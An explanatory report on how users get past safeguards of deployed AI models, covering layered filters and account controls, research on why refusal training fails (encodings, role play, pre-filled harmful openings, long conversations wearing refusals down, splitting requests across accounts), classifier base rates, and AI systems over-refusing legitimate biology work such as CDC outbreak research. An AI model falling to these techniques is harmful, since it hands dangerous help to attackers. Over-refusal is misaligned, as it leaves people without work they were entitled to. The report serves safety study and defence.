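# How malicious users get past the safeguards of deployed AI models, and what firms then face

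## What protects a deployed model, and what counts as getting past it?

Companies that offer AI chatbots and image generators forbid some uses of them, such as asking for weapon instructions or for a nude picture of a real person without that person's consent. A safeguard is any measure a firm takes to stop a model in public use from producing forbidden content. Some users try to get that content anyway, which is called circumvention or, more popularly, jailbreaking. The firm that builds a model is its developer, and the firm that offers it to users is its deployer. Often one firm is both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

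No firm has a complete defence. *Malicious Use Of Generative AI* (2025), a December overview by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits and researches for Congress, says that no current generative system is immune to misuse, even with safeguards. These systems cannot easily tell harmless requests from malicious ones, and attackers can disguise their requests in many ways. GAO mentions researchers who reported getting past a new system's safeguards one day after its release. It also warns that safeguards take continuous work and significant resources to maintain, while developers' incentives mostly reward performance. GAO notes that the overview is not an audit product, and it contains no new testing. But Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, also wrote in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it is probably impossible to make any model fully proof against jailbreaks. OpenAI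 calls them "an endemic issue for AI models" in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety document for a model it released in September 2026.

### One request, from login to ban

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and it writes by making one prediction after another. A diffusion model makes a picture by starting from random noise and removing the noise step by step until an image that fits the description remains. Some image services may work differently. OpenAI declined to specify the design of its Images 2.0 model, The Next Web reported in *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws*. In safety training, the developer trains a model further to decline forbidden requests, often using example answers written by people and rewards based on human preferences. This does not reliably erase what the model learned earlier.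 NIST (2025), the US standards institute, describes attackers who try to recover the harmful capabilities that safety training was supposed to curb.

Suppose a user asks a chat service for code that breaks into a company's server. OpenAI describes its safeguards for Astra in enough detail to follow such a request most of the way through them.

The safeguards on a request depend first on the user's account, so two people who type the same words can face different ones. OpenAI runs access programmes that give security researchers and biologists fuller answers in their field after it has vetted them. For accounts that it assesses as higher risk, it uses a stricter version of the model's behaviour, which refuses a wider range of requests.

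The next safeguard is classifiers, separate models that screen prompts or outputs and flag or block some of them. At OpenAI, a fast classifier flags messages that touch on biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then sorts those messages by type of threat. Anthropic's classifiers for Claude Fable 5, a model from June 2026, can block a request, in which case an older, less capable Claude model answers it instead.

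If the request gets through, it reaches the model together with the system prompt, a set of instructions in ordinary language that the deployer places ahead of the user's message. The system prompt might tell the model that it is a financial assistant and should stay on that subject. This is a soft barrier because the instructions and the user's message arrive as one stretch of text, and the model must have learned which takes priority. In OpenAI's automated tests, Astra resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranking instructions.

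The model itself may now refuse. OpenAI tested this layer by switching off the surrounding safeguards and using a fixed set of cybersecurity prompts that attacking models had written to defeat earlier GPT models. Astra refused 91.5% of them, and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, refused 59%. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol because the prompts were developed against its generation. Without the other safeguards, Astra still gave harmful help on roughly one prompt in twelve because of weaknesses in safety training.

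While the model writes, another set of classifiers monitors its internal activity. If the patterns there suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the text on the user's screen, runs a second check, and then either blocks the answer or lets it continue. These classifiers also miss some harmful content.

The last layer works after the fact. OpenAI reviews accounts that cross certain risk thresholds, sometimes with human reviewers, and can add monitoring, restrict access, or suspend or ban the user. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, if a business that builds on OpenAI's models does not attach an identifier to each of its end users, its whole organisation may temporarily lose access when suspicious traffic passes the threshold, including for innocent users. If the business does attach identifiers, OpenAI can cut off the one user instead.

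Image services apply safeguards in a similar order. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* describes a policy check before the request reaches the image model, a check on the text and any uploaded picture, a check on the finished image before the user sees it, and later review of accounts. OpenAI tested the whole system with prompts designed to produce forbidden images. For the main model, 77.0% ended in a harmless picture, 21.9% in a block and 1.09% in a forbidden picture that would have reached the user. For sexual prompts, the figures were 10.4%, 89.1% and 0.52%. Protection in that category came mostly from blocking, so a service without those blocks would have to rely mainly on the image model itself.

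Every layer also blocks some people it should let through. Before Astra's launch, OpenAI warned in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the extra checks would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work, including defensive security work.

### A definition

Circumvention means deliberately obtaining content that a firm intended a working safeguard to block. NIST's close equivalent is "misuse enablement", in which an attacker deliberately gets around the owner's technical restrictions on how a system is used.

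When a model has several layers of safeguards, a user can get past one and still not obtain the blocked content. In June 2026 a researcher said they had jailbroken Fable 5. According to SecurityWeek, Anthropic replied that overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the safeguards that run separately from it, that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general information already in public sources. This is the company's account of its own product. If it is right, the researcher got past the trained refusals but obtained nothing that the other layers were meant to stop.

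Users can also get past a safeguard without doing any harm. Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it believes are probably innocent, because a wide "safety margin" makes it less likely that a dangerous request slips by. Someone who talks the system into answering one of these innocent requests has got past a safeguard but gained very little. A narrow jailbreak is worse because it unlocks one harmful behaviour, and a universal jailbreak is worst because a single method works across a whole class of forbidden requests. Anthropic has drafted a scale from 0 to 4 for the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks. It rates a method by what it gives an attacker beyond existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easy it is to find. Even a clever method scores 0 if it adds nothing to what attackers already have.

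### What circumvention is not

If a firm has built no safeguard against a particular use, a user who gets the model's help with it has not got past anything. Anthropic's cybersecurity classifiers for Fable 5, for example, do not cover cheating in video games, solving captchas or scams that involve no malware. Separate classifiers cover some activities outside their scope, and Anthropic does not regard others as harmful. Whether users got past a safeguard is disputed in the case of Grok's image editor. Its owner says that users deliberately worked around the protections, while its accusers say that the protections were never adequate.

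A firm may also loosen a safeguard on purpose. OpenAI's Daybreak Blue setting does this for approved security teams, who need to prove that a flaw is real before they fix it. On test tasks that asked for a proof-of-concept exploit (code that demonstrates a flaw), Astra completed 2.4% under default settings and 92% under Daybreak Blue. An approved tester who receives such code is using the product as OpenAI intends. However, OpenAI keeps monitoring these users, and its threat model includes approved people who work outside their agreed scope.

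Stolen or unauthorised access is a different kind of failure. According to the blog post *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026), a group on the chat platform Discord reached Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had limited to selected organisations, by guessing its web address from the company's naming conventions and using a contractor's access. The account is second-hand. If it is accurate, ordinary computer security failed, and nobody had to persuade the model of anything. Whoever takes over an approved account also inherits its looser safeguards, which is why OpenAI requires individual members to turn on stronger account security before they can use Daybreak Blue.

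Prompt injection is the attack hardest to keep separate from jailbreaking. Somebody hides instructions in a web page or document, and a model that reads the material on another person's behalf follows them. The attacker is a third party, and the user is often the victim. Organisations use the terms inconsistently. OpenAI applies "direct" prompt injection to a user's own attempts to override the system's instructions, and NIST treats a jailbreak as one kind of "direct prompting attack". An earlier NIST edition classed jailbreaking as prompt injection, which the programmer Simon Willison, in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, called a misclassification. His objection has merit, because a firm deciding whom to ban and whom to warn needs to know whether the user was the attacker or the target.

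### Three awkward users

A user might falsely tell a chatbot that she is a nurse and ask about dangerous doses of a medicine. If the service would have given any adult the same answer, her lie circumvented nothing. If the firm wanted only clinicians to have the answer, she did circumvent a safeguard, but a weak one, because the firm took her word for it. Security work has the same difficulty. Anthropic says that legitimate hacking differs from the harmful kind in who does it and under what authorisation, and a user's message can't prove either. Anthropic's assessment of Mythos 5.1 found that the model accepts "unverifiable claims of authorization" somewhat more readily than Claude Opus 5. An identity check outside the conversation is a much better test than the model's judgement of what a user claims.

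A second user wants help with something forbidden and breaks it into questions that are each harmless. OpenAI's threat model for Astra includes this tactic, describing users who combine "individually permissible steps" across sessions, accounts and products. Whether it counts as circumvention depends on what the firm was trying to block. If its safeguards check one message at a time and the firm never tried to catch the pattern, every answer was allowed, and this is better described as a gap in the safeguards. If the firm does track patterns across conversations, a user who spreads the questions over several accounts to stay below the detection threshold is circumventing its safeguards.

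The third user simply asks and gets the answer. This isn't a jailbreak, even though the content is forbidden, because the user did nothing to get past a safeguard. Either there was no safeguard or it failed on a plain request, and a safeguard that fails on plain requests is hard to call a working one. The distinction is less clear when a safeguard fails only rarely. A filter that stops 99 out of 100 plain requests is working by most standards, and someone who resubmits the same request until it gets through is circumventing the filter by persistence.

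These distinctions matter legally. A firm that says users defeated its protections is blaming someone else's wrongdoing, and the dispute becomes whether this was foreseeable misuse, meaning improper use that a reasonable maker would expect and so must design against. If the protections were missing, the firm cannot make that argument, and its own design decision becomes the issue. The most useful evidence is often what happened when people made the request in ordinary words, and the firm's records of what it had tried to block.

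### What falls on the firm afterwards

Incident-response exposure is the sum of the duties, costs and legal liability that land on a firm once misuse has got through. Its parts are:

- containment, which means closing the hole, suspending accounts or a whole service, and dealing with content already in circulation
- reports to authorities, where the law or an agreement requires them
- lawsuits, above all from people whom the content harmed
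- action by regulators and governments, up to restrictions on the product
- the running cost of staff, computing, lost business and stricter filters that turn away legitimate users.

The consequences for a firm can be out of proportion to the harm. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Researchers at Amazon found a way to make it identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After the US government learned of their report, it imposed export controls on June 12 that barred foreign nationals from Fable 5 and from Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it cut off every user of both models. According to Anthropic's own tests, weaker models already on the market could find the same vulnerabilities and write the same demonstration.

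Fable 5 came back on July 1 with a new classifier. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also flags more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic promised to notify the government promptly of significant jailbreaks, opened a programme for outside researchers to report them, and began setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock.

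## Why does a chat model trained to refuse still comply?

When OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra's safety training without the model's other safeguards, some hostile prompts still got through. Researchers have been explaining such failures since 2023. The leading firms do not let outsiders inspect their models, so much of the detailed evidence comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download. These are usually smaller than the models behind commercial chatbots.

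### Conflicting goals and unfamiliar requests

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) proposed two explanations that researchers still use. One is competing objectives. Developers train a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but an attacker can write a prompt that the model can refuse only by disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or by breaking off in a way that ordinary text almost never does. Training makes some answers more likely than others but doesn't guarantee a refusal, so the model sometimes follows the other two goals instead.

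The second explanation is mismatched generalisation. A model's general training covers far more languages, formats and styles than its safety training does, so the model can understand and answer some requests in forms it never learned to refuse.

Wei and colleagues tried about thirty methods on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. They used 32 harmful requests taken or adapted from the developers' own red-teaming (authorised attempts to defeat a system's safeguards to find weaknesses). When asked plainly, GPT-4 complied with 3% of the requests and Claude with none. But for every request, at least one method worked on each model. On a further 317 requests that both GPT-4 and Claude refused when asked plainly, the three best methods together succeeded on 96% for GPT-4 and 99% for Claude. The researchers checked whether answers were on topic but did not grade their accuracy, so these figures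 show how often refusals failed but give little indication of how useful the answers were.

One method used instructions about wording that left the model little room to refuse. It worked on 25% of the requests to GPT-4, but on none when the researchers reversed those instructions, as competing objectives would predict. Another method put requests into an unusual encoding. GPT-3.5 Turbo was mostly protected because it usually couldn't understand them, whereas GPT-4, the more capable model, could read the encoding and complied with 34% of the requests.

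Anthropic had apparently trained Claude v1.3 to refuse harmful role play, and every role-play method failed on it. Claude even refused a harmless request framed as role play, so the training also hindered legitimate users. Other methods still worked. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because their goals would still conflict and safety training would have more skills to cover.

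They could not look inside the commercial models, so they confirmed the two causes only indirectly. Two years later, *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still called these causes a prominent hypothesis and said the reasons for failure were not well understood.

*Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives better evidence on mismatched generalisation because the researchers could change the safety data themselves. Changing the data altered which hostile prompts succeeded more than changing the training run did. Almost all of the difference came from prompts in WildJailbreak, a public collection, which fits with the researchers having removed WildJailbreak examples from the safety data. The test covers three base models and only one alternative set of safety data, but it suggests, as Wei and colleagues would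 expect, that what a model resists depends heavily on what its safety examples looked like.

Newer training can extend that coverage. *Beyond Routine Compliance* (2026) trained models on trick questions that contain reasoning traps. This made the models harder to jailbreak in most settings and consistently strengthened the safety training that followed, though the models also refused more harmless requests. According to the paper's theory, the benefit depends on how much the disguises in an attack overlap with the tricks in training. The training would therefore protect less against a sufficiently different disguise.

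### Refusals that depend on the first few words

A chat model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and chooses each one based on all the text before it. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training mostly changes how the model chooses the first few tokens of its response. They called this shallow safety alignment.

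A little probability shows why such a shortcut is available. Let x be a harmful request and h a harmful answer with first token h₁. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁).

Training can push the product close to zero by shrinking only the first factor, so that the model almost never starts the harmful answer. But if the model does start, this training has not made it any less likely to finish.

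Qi and colleagues compared safety-trained models with their base versions, the same models before safety training. They took 330 harmful requests, each paired with a prewritten harmful answer. At each position in the answer, they calculated the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models' next-token predictions, which measures how much the predictions differ and is zero when they are identical. In both the Llama 2 and Gemma families, the divergence was large for the first few tokens and much smaller afterwards, so partway through a harmful answer, the safety-trained model predicted much as its base version did.

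The safety-trained Llama 2 model began its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1% of the time. The version without safety training gave harmful answers to 68.6% of these requests, but to only 2.1% when researchers started its answers with a short apology and refusal. This version had already learned from ordinary text that compliance rarely follows a refusal, so safety training had to do little more than teach it to open with a refusal.

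The usual training methods don't push a model to learn more than how to open with a refusal. People who write example answers don't begin with harmful instructions and then switch to a refusal. When a developer instead rewards or penalises the model's own answers, the model soon opens nearly all its answers to harmful requests with a refusal, so it is almost never penalised for what follows a harmful opening.

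An ordinary chat user cannot write the start of the model's answer, although some interfaces for software developers have allowed it. Qi and colleagues argue that several other kinds of attack exploit the same weakness indirectly, by making a compliant opening more likely. To repair it, they trained the Llama 2 chat model further on 256 examples in which an answer starts out harmful and then turns into a refusal. They mixed in ordinary requests to preserve its general ability. The share of harmful answers fell in every test:

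| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| First 5 tokens of a harmful answer supplied | 42.1% | 2.8% |
| First 40 tokens supplied | 57.0% | 4.5% |
| Computer-optimised text added to the request | 36.5% | 18.4% |
| Unusual settings for choosing tokens | 54.9% | 11.3% |

The retraining slightly reduced the model's general quality. Its answers won 49.5% of comparisons with an older OpenAI model, down from 51.8% before. But the optimised text still worked on nearly a fifth of requests, and an attacker who could retrain the model on harmful examples could still undo its safety.

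The fine-tuning attack also supports the diagnosis. When the researchers fine-tuned the original chat model (trained it further) on 100 harmful examples, six small updates raised its rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 87.9%, and the largest changes were in the first few tokens. A full run of the attack raised the rate to 88.9%, but to only 4.6% when the researchers restrained changes to the first five tokens in particular. A firm that lets customers fine-tune its models could use a similar restraint.

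More recent models have the same problem. Zhang, Estornell and colleagues (2025) found in *Any-Depth Alignment* that 25 tokens of a harmful answer were enough to cut refusals from nearly 100% to below 10% in several models, including OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss. Claude Sonnet 4 resisted longer but refused less than 25% of the time after 100 tokens. They also tested a Gemma 2 model that had received the deeper training. After 500 tokens it refused between 47% and 61% of requests, depending on the test set, while the ordinary version refused almost none. Deeper training clearly helped, but its protection seems to weaken when the harmful text is longer than in the training examples. Those used by Qi and colleagues contained at most 100 tokens of harmful text.

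Zhang and colleagues' remedy needs no retraining. Chat software places a marker before each of the model's turns, and refusal training ties refusals closely to that marker. Their system reinserts the marker at intervals as the model writes, lets the model produce a few trial words, and stops the answer if those words are a refusal. This raised Claude Sonnet 4's refusal rate back above 95%, even after 500 harmful tokens. In the open-weight models, a simple test of the internal activity at the marker did better still, keeping refusals near 100% at up to 2,500 tokens with few false alarms. Evidently, the models still had the information needed to refuse midway through a harmful answer but made little use of it in normal writing.

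Training methods have improved too. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that training in stages suppressed unsafe text about three times as strongly as a standard method across three models. Between tokens 20 and 100, where the effect of shallow training has usually faded, it was still 2.7 times as strong.

### Does reasoning before the answer help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, which should give them a chance to recognize a disguised request. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series models the text of its safety rules and trained them to reason about those rules before answering. On one of OpenAI's hardest jailbreak tests, o1 scored 84 out of 100, up from 22 for earlier models, according to the launch announcement reproduced in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*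 (2026).

More reasoning time also helped, even without special training against the attacks. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) let o1-preview and o1-mini reason for longer. The attackers' success rate fell towards zero in many cases, with important exceptions.

Results for open-weight models are less encouraging. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) studied four of them, from the Qwen, Olmo, Phi and GPT-OSS families. A simple statistical test of a model's internal activity at the first token of its reasoning predicted whether it would eventually refuse, scoring between 0.84 and 0.95, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. After the first fifth of the reasoning, the outcome rarely changed. The text sometimes swung between refusal and compliance, as if the model were deliberating,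 but 71% to 92% of these swings had no measurable effect on the final answer.

Ri and colleagues then compared the same models with reasoning switched on and off. The usual outcome stayed the same for 70% to 97% of requests. Where it changed, no model got better at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. Nine defences meant to encourage safer reasoning mostly failed to improve both, too. One cut Qwen's compliance with harmful requests from 86.9% to 30.9%, but raised its refusals of harmless requests from 6.0% to 44.6%. Many of the harmless requests were chosen to look suspicious, but a firm would still struggle to sell a chatbot that refused nearly half of them.

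These findings may be compatible with OpenAI's. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) found that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already robust and the attack resembles its training data. OpenAI's models had far more safety training than a typical small open-weight model, so they had more to gain from extra reasoning. Ri and colleagues say their results may not carry over to much larger models. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that more reasoning made smaller open models more robust too when it was hidden from attackers, but less robust when attackers could read it.

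Training a model to reason about safety also leaves some of its old behaviour in place. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, trained six small models on safety reasoning written by seven stronger ones. The small models learned to reason about safety but still sometimes gave harmful answers. When the researchers drew eight answers to each request, many of the requests that had drawn a harmful answer on a single try got a safe one more than half the time. The harmful answers were also closer to what the model would have produced before this training. Choosing whichever of the eight answers was furthest from the original model cut attack success by 28% to 35% on three tests, with some loss of general ability. The training had therefore suppressed the old behaviour inconsistently, and whether a user got a harmful answer depended partly on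 chance.

### How long conversations wear refusals down

Most safety tests, including those of Ri and colleagues, score a model's answer to a single question. In real use, a person can push back after a refusal or approach a forbidden subject through a series of ordinary questions.

In *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models from OpenAI, Meta and Google. A second copy of each model played a user who kept pursuing a harmful goal, and a separate classifier judged whether each reply was safe. Conversations started with either a request for specialised medical advice or one about building weapons. The first reply was safe 85% to 100% of the time, the sixth 38% to 61%, and the fifty-first 15% to 44%.

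The simulated user's messages tended to look safer as the conversation went on. If the model had been responding only to the latest message, its replies should have become safer too. Salmani and Lewis suggest that the conversation history shapes the replies, because earlier requests and partial concessions stay in the text the model reads, and the most likely continuation of a conversation full of concessions is another concession. They caution that a message can look harmless to a classifier while still advancing the harmful goal. The evidence is also limited to two requests and one automatic judge.

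*TAF-MED* (2026) found the same weakness in commercial models across 4,000 conversations with users who said they intended to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance rose from 26.4% of first replies to 63.0% of second replies, then fell to 53.1%. Of the conversations that began safely, 61.4% later became unsafe. That rate was 24.4% for Grok 4.3 and 96.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so a rate as high as 61.4% is not inevitable. Many real people in that position would be worried patients, not attackers, which makes the result more troubling in one way, since it took no skill to produce. In *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese medical test, the median safety score similarly fell from about 9.5 to 5.5 over three turns.

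A chat model may comply partly because the early messages in a harmful conversation can look harmless. *MTMCS-Bench* (2026), a test for models that read both text and images, includes pairs of conversations whose first two user messages are identical. Only the last message makes one of them harmful. Refusing early would fail the harmless user, but a model that looked only at the last message could miss harm that depends on the earlier ones.

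A firm may be able to detect that a model is becoming less likely to refuse by measuring its internal activity. *State-Dependent Safety Failures in Multi-Turn Language Model Interaction* (2026) found that activity associated with refusal weakens as a harmful conversation proceeds. But that activity is also low in innocent technical discussions and creative writing, so a firm would need to combine it with other signs. Some of the apparent weakening of refusal may also be the model losing track of its instructions, since long exchanges affect more than safety. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) cites research in which performance on ordinary tasks fell by 39% on average when the instructions arrived over several turns.

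### The same words from different people

If a toxicology student and a would-be poisoner type the same question, and nothing else about their accounts or conversations differs, the model receives the same input from both. Training therefore can't make it answer one and refuse the other. The developer can only choose how to balance two kinds of mistakes, helping some dangerous people and turning away some honest ones.

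Asking users to explain themselves helps little because some will lie, like the supposed nurse described earlier. Training a model to take context into account makes it more useful to real professionals but also easier to deceive. This weakness comes from missing information, so better reasoning would not fix it.

Developers can make safety depend less on guessing what the user intends. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (OpenAI, 2025) describes training that instead judges how safe the answer is. It penalises unsafe answers according to their severity and rewards helpful ones, including answers that offer only general information or a safer alternative. On questions with both harmless and harmful uses, GPT-5 was safer than o3, which had learned to refuse in the older way, and its remaining failures were less severe. It was also more helpful. This approach is probably the most sensible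 response to the problem, since a general answer does limited damage even when the user has lied.

A model trained to refuse still has to distinguish consistently between requests it should answer and requests it shouldn't. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026) presents the same task in harmless, ambiguous and malicious versions, and found models that looked safe on average but behaved inconsistently across versions. Some changed their behaviour after a minor rewording. Others gave answers that were abstract, as intended, but still unsafe.

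### A theorem about unlikely behaviour

All of these weaknesses involve behaviour that training has made rare but not removed. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) proved in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that, under certain assumptions, there is always some prompt that will bring such behaviour back.

They start by supposing that every sentence has a score for some behaviour, from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). They then treat the model as a mixture of two sources of text:

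P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

Here P₋ is a badly behaved component, P₊ a well-behaved one, and α the weight of the bad component before anyone has typed anything. Safety training makes α small. The theorem needs three assumptions:

- α is greater than zero.
- The bad component's average score is no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt.
- The two components stay distinguishable. In text drawn from the bad component, the average KL divergence between their predictions for the next sentence stays above some positive number β, however long the text becomes.

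Then for any ε > 0, however small, there is a prompt after which the model's expected score is below γ + ε. In other words, the model behaves almost as badly as its bad component. The length of prompt that guarantees this, in sentences, is

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4).

The proof works by updating the odds in favour of the bad component, which start at α/(1 − α). A prompt s multiplies those odds by P₋(s)/P₊(s), which is how many times more likely the bad component is than the good one to produce that text. Each sentence typical of the bad component multiplies the odds by roughly e^β on average, so even very small odds grow quickly.

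From experiments on Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimated log 1/α at between 18 and 30 and β at between 5 and 20. If log 1/α is 20 and β is 10, the bad component starts with a weight of about two in a billion. With ε at 0.1, the formula then gives 2.4, so three sentences are enough. Making the bad component a million times rarer would add only about 1.4 sentences. Generating many answers and keeping the best-behaved one also adds little, because the required length grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A protective system prompt does more, because the attacker's text must grow in proportion to the system prompt's length.

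The theorem also covers conversations. A model's early refusals count as evidence for the well-behaved component, so an attacker needs more text in total than in a single prompt. The same reasoning can explain the decline that Salmani and Lewis measured, because a concession in the history would count as evidence for the badly behaved component.

Wolf and colleagues tested their prediction on Llama 2 13B chat, using a copy they had fine-tuned to be disagreeable as a stand-in for the bad component. About three sentences of the copy's text made the chat model disagreeable too, and a standard protective prompt delayed this by about one sentence. They also estimated that β was five times smaller in the version without safety training. This hints that safety training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out with a prompt, though they leave this as a conjecture.

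The result is weaker in practice than it sounds, because it proves that a prompt exists and gives a sufficient length but does not show how hard the prompt is to find. The proof draws the prompt from the bad component itself, which no user of a commercial chatbot has. Wolf and colleagues needed a model they could download and retrain just to make an approximate copy of that component. Only experiments can show whether a search without such a copy would take minutes or years.

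The mixture is also an assumption. Any model's output can be written as a sum of two parts, but it is much less certain that a real model's parts stay distinguishable in the way the theorem requires. If training removed a behaviour completely, so that α was zero, the theorem would not apply. The theorem also covers only the next sentence. One disagreeable remark is far easier to produce than several pages of correct technical instructions, and a model that lacks the knowledge cannot supply it whatever the prompt. Finally, the theorem describes a model with no other safeguards around it. A separate filter may still block the answer, and the firm may ban the account before the user finds a prompt that works.

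## Why do filters around the model miss harmful requests?

Trained refusals sometimes fail, so firms rely on classifiers to catch what gets through. A classifier gives each text a score, and the firm sets the threshold at which the system blocks it. The choice of threshold explains much of what filters miss and most of what they wrongly block.

### Scores and thresholds

A typical classifier is a language model that its developer has trained further on texts labelled harmful or harmless. It gives each new text a score between 0 and 1, roughly the probability that the text is harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above the firm's threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful text but also blocks more harmless text. To catch more harmful text without blocking more harmless text, the firm needs a better classifier.

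*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes in detail how Anthropic builds its filters. The researchers start with a "constitution", a plain-language list of what users may and may not get. The version for chemical weapons allows explaining high-school chemistry but forbids helping someone acquire restricted chemicals. A model without safety training writes example requests and answers for both allowed and forbidden content. Software then translates, rephrases and disguises these examples to add variety. The researchers train one classifier on the requests and another on the answers. To change what the filters block, they edit the list, generate new examples and train again.

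Answers are hard to screen because chat services display text while the model is still writing. The answer classifier therefore gives a new score after every token, estimating from the text so far whether the complete answer will be harmful. If the score crosses the threshold, the answer stops, but the user has already read the beginning. A single false alarm also cuts off a harmless answer. To reduce false alarms, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, averaged the scores over 16 tokens when training one of their classifiers, so that one odd word would matter less. They also changed the training to barely penalise the classifier for scoring the harmless opening of a harmful answer as harmless.

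Sharma and colleagues set the threshold by first deciding how often the filters could wrongly block customers' requests, which limited how many attacks the filters could catch. On longer conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chats, the filters could raise the share of requests wrongly blocked by no more than half a percentage point. The limits were looser for single questions and for harmless prompts written to look suspicious. Among the settings that met these limits, they chose the one that caught the most attacks.

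### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a chat service receives 10 million requests a day, of which 100 are malicious. Its filter catches 95% of the malicious requests and has a false positive rate of 0.1%, meaning that it wrongly flags one harmless request in a thousand. Each day it flags 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 harmless ones. The share of flags that are right is

95 / (95 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%,

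or fewer than 1 in 100. The numbers are invented, but any filter that looks for something very rare has this problem. If π is the malicious share of requests, t the share of those that the filter catches, and f the false positive rate, then

share of flags that are right = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f).

When malicious requests are very rare, the share of flags that are correct is close to πt/f, where π is the fraction of requests that are malicious, t is the fraction of malicious requests the filter catches, and f is the false positive rate, the fraction of harmless requests it wrongly flags. Catching every malicious request would raise the share of correct flags only from 0.94% to 0.99%, while halving the false positive rate would nearly double it. For half the flags to be correct, the filter could wrongly flag only about one harmless request in 100,000.

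A firm that banned everyone its filter flagged would therefore ban about a hundred innocent people for each attacker. It can instead use the first flag to trigger a closer check. In Cunningham and colleagues' final system, a classifier that uses very little compute sends about 5.5% of traffic to a more accurate one, and together they refuse 0.05% of all traffic. At 10 million requests a day, that would mean 550,000 second checks and 5,000 refusals. A firm can also make a flag less disruptive for the user, as Anthropic does when it passes a blocked request to a less capable model.

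Counting flags by account helps too, though less than it would if errors were independent. In that case, an innocent user who sent 20 requests would have a 2% chance of at least one false flag, but only about a 1 in 5,000 chance of two or more. But a toxicologist asks about poisons every working day, and a filter that wrongly flags one of those questions will probably flag the next.

The filter in the example also misses five malicious requests a day, or about 1,800 a year. That may be acceptable for insults, but OpenAI's head of safety systems, Johannes Heidecke, said that even 99% accuracy would not be enough for biological risk (Fortune, 2025). Users can also try repeatedly. Someone with an independent 5% chance of success on each attempt would have better than even odds of succeeding at least once in 14 attempts, though by then the filter would probably have flagged the account a dozen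 times.

### The price of over-refusal

Over-refusal means declining legitimate requests because they resemble forbidden ones. It is especially harmful in biology, where useful and dangerous work can require the same steps. As Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out, scientists who make a live vaccine must grow the pathogen it protects against, and the developers of the blood-pressure drug captopril isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

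Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with almost all biology questions blocked, including ones it considered almost certainly harmless. It said the alternative was to delay the whole model for weeks or months while it refined the filter. In August it retrained the classifier on a more detailed constitution, and in its own tests the number of biology requests diverted to a weaker model fell by about 85%. People could now ask Fable 5 about lab results and symptoms, but questions on virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to the weaker model. Anthropic acknowledged that this meant Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development.

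Firms disagree about how much over-refusal to accept. Alexandra Sanderford, a safety leader at Anthropic, told the New York Times that the company accepts "some over-refusal out of an abundance of caution", according to Ynetnews' *AI chatbots showed scientists how to make biological weapons, NYT reports*. The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes*, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that OpenAI executives told staff the models shouldn't refuse too often, because refusals could block health researchers. Both positions are defensible, but their mistakes affect different people. A biologist notices a wrong refusal at once and can complain, whereas the victims of a missed request may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

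Filters can block people doing legitimate work, as reportedly happened during a hantavirus outbreak in 2026. The strain could spread from person to person, and the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) had more than 100 staff on its response at the peak before ending it on June 24, according to AJMC. Claude's restrictions blocked CDC researchers working with pathogen information during the outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026). The article mentions this in one sentence and doesn't say which Claude model was involved, what the researchers asked or whether the refusals delayed their work. A forum post by pell, *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*, offers weak support. It describes Claude stopping a chat on that subject and offering to continue it with an older model. The refusals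 are plausible, but nobody has shown that they harmed the outbreak response.

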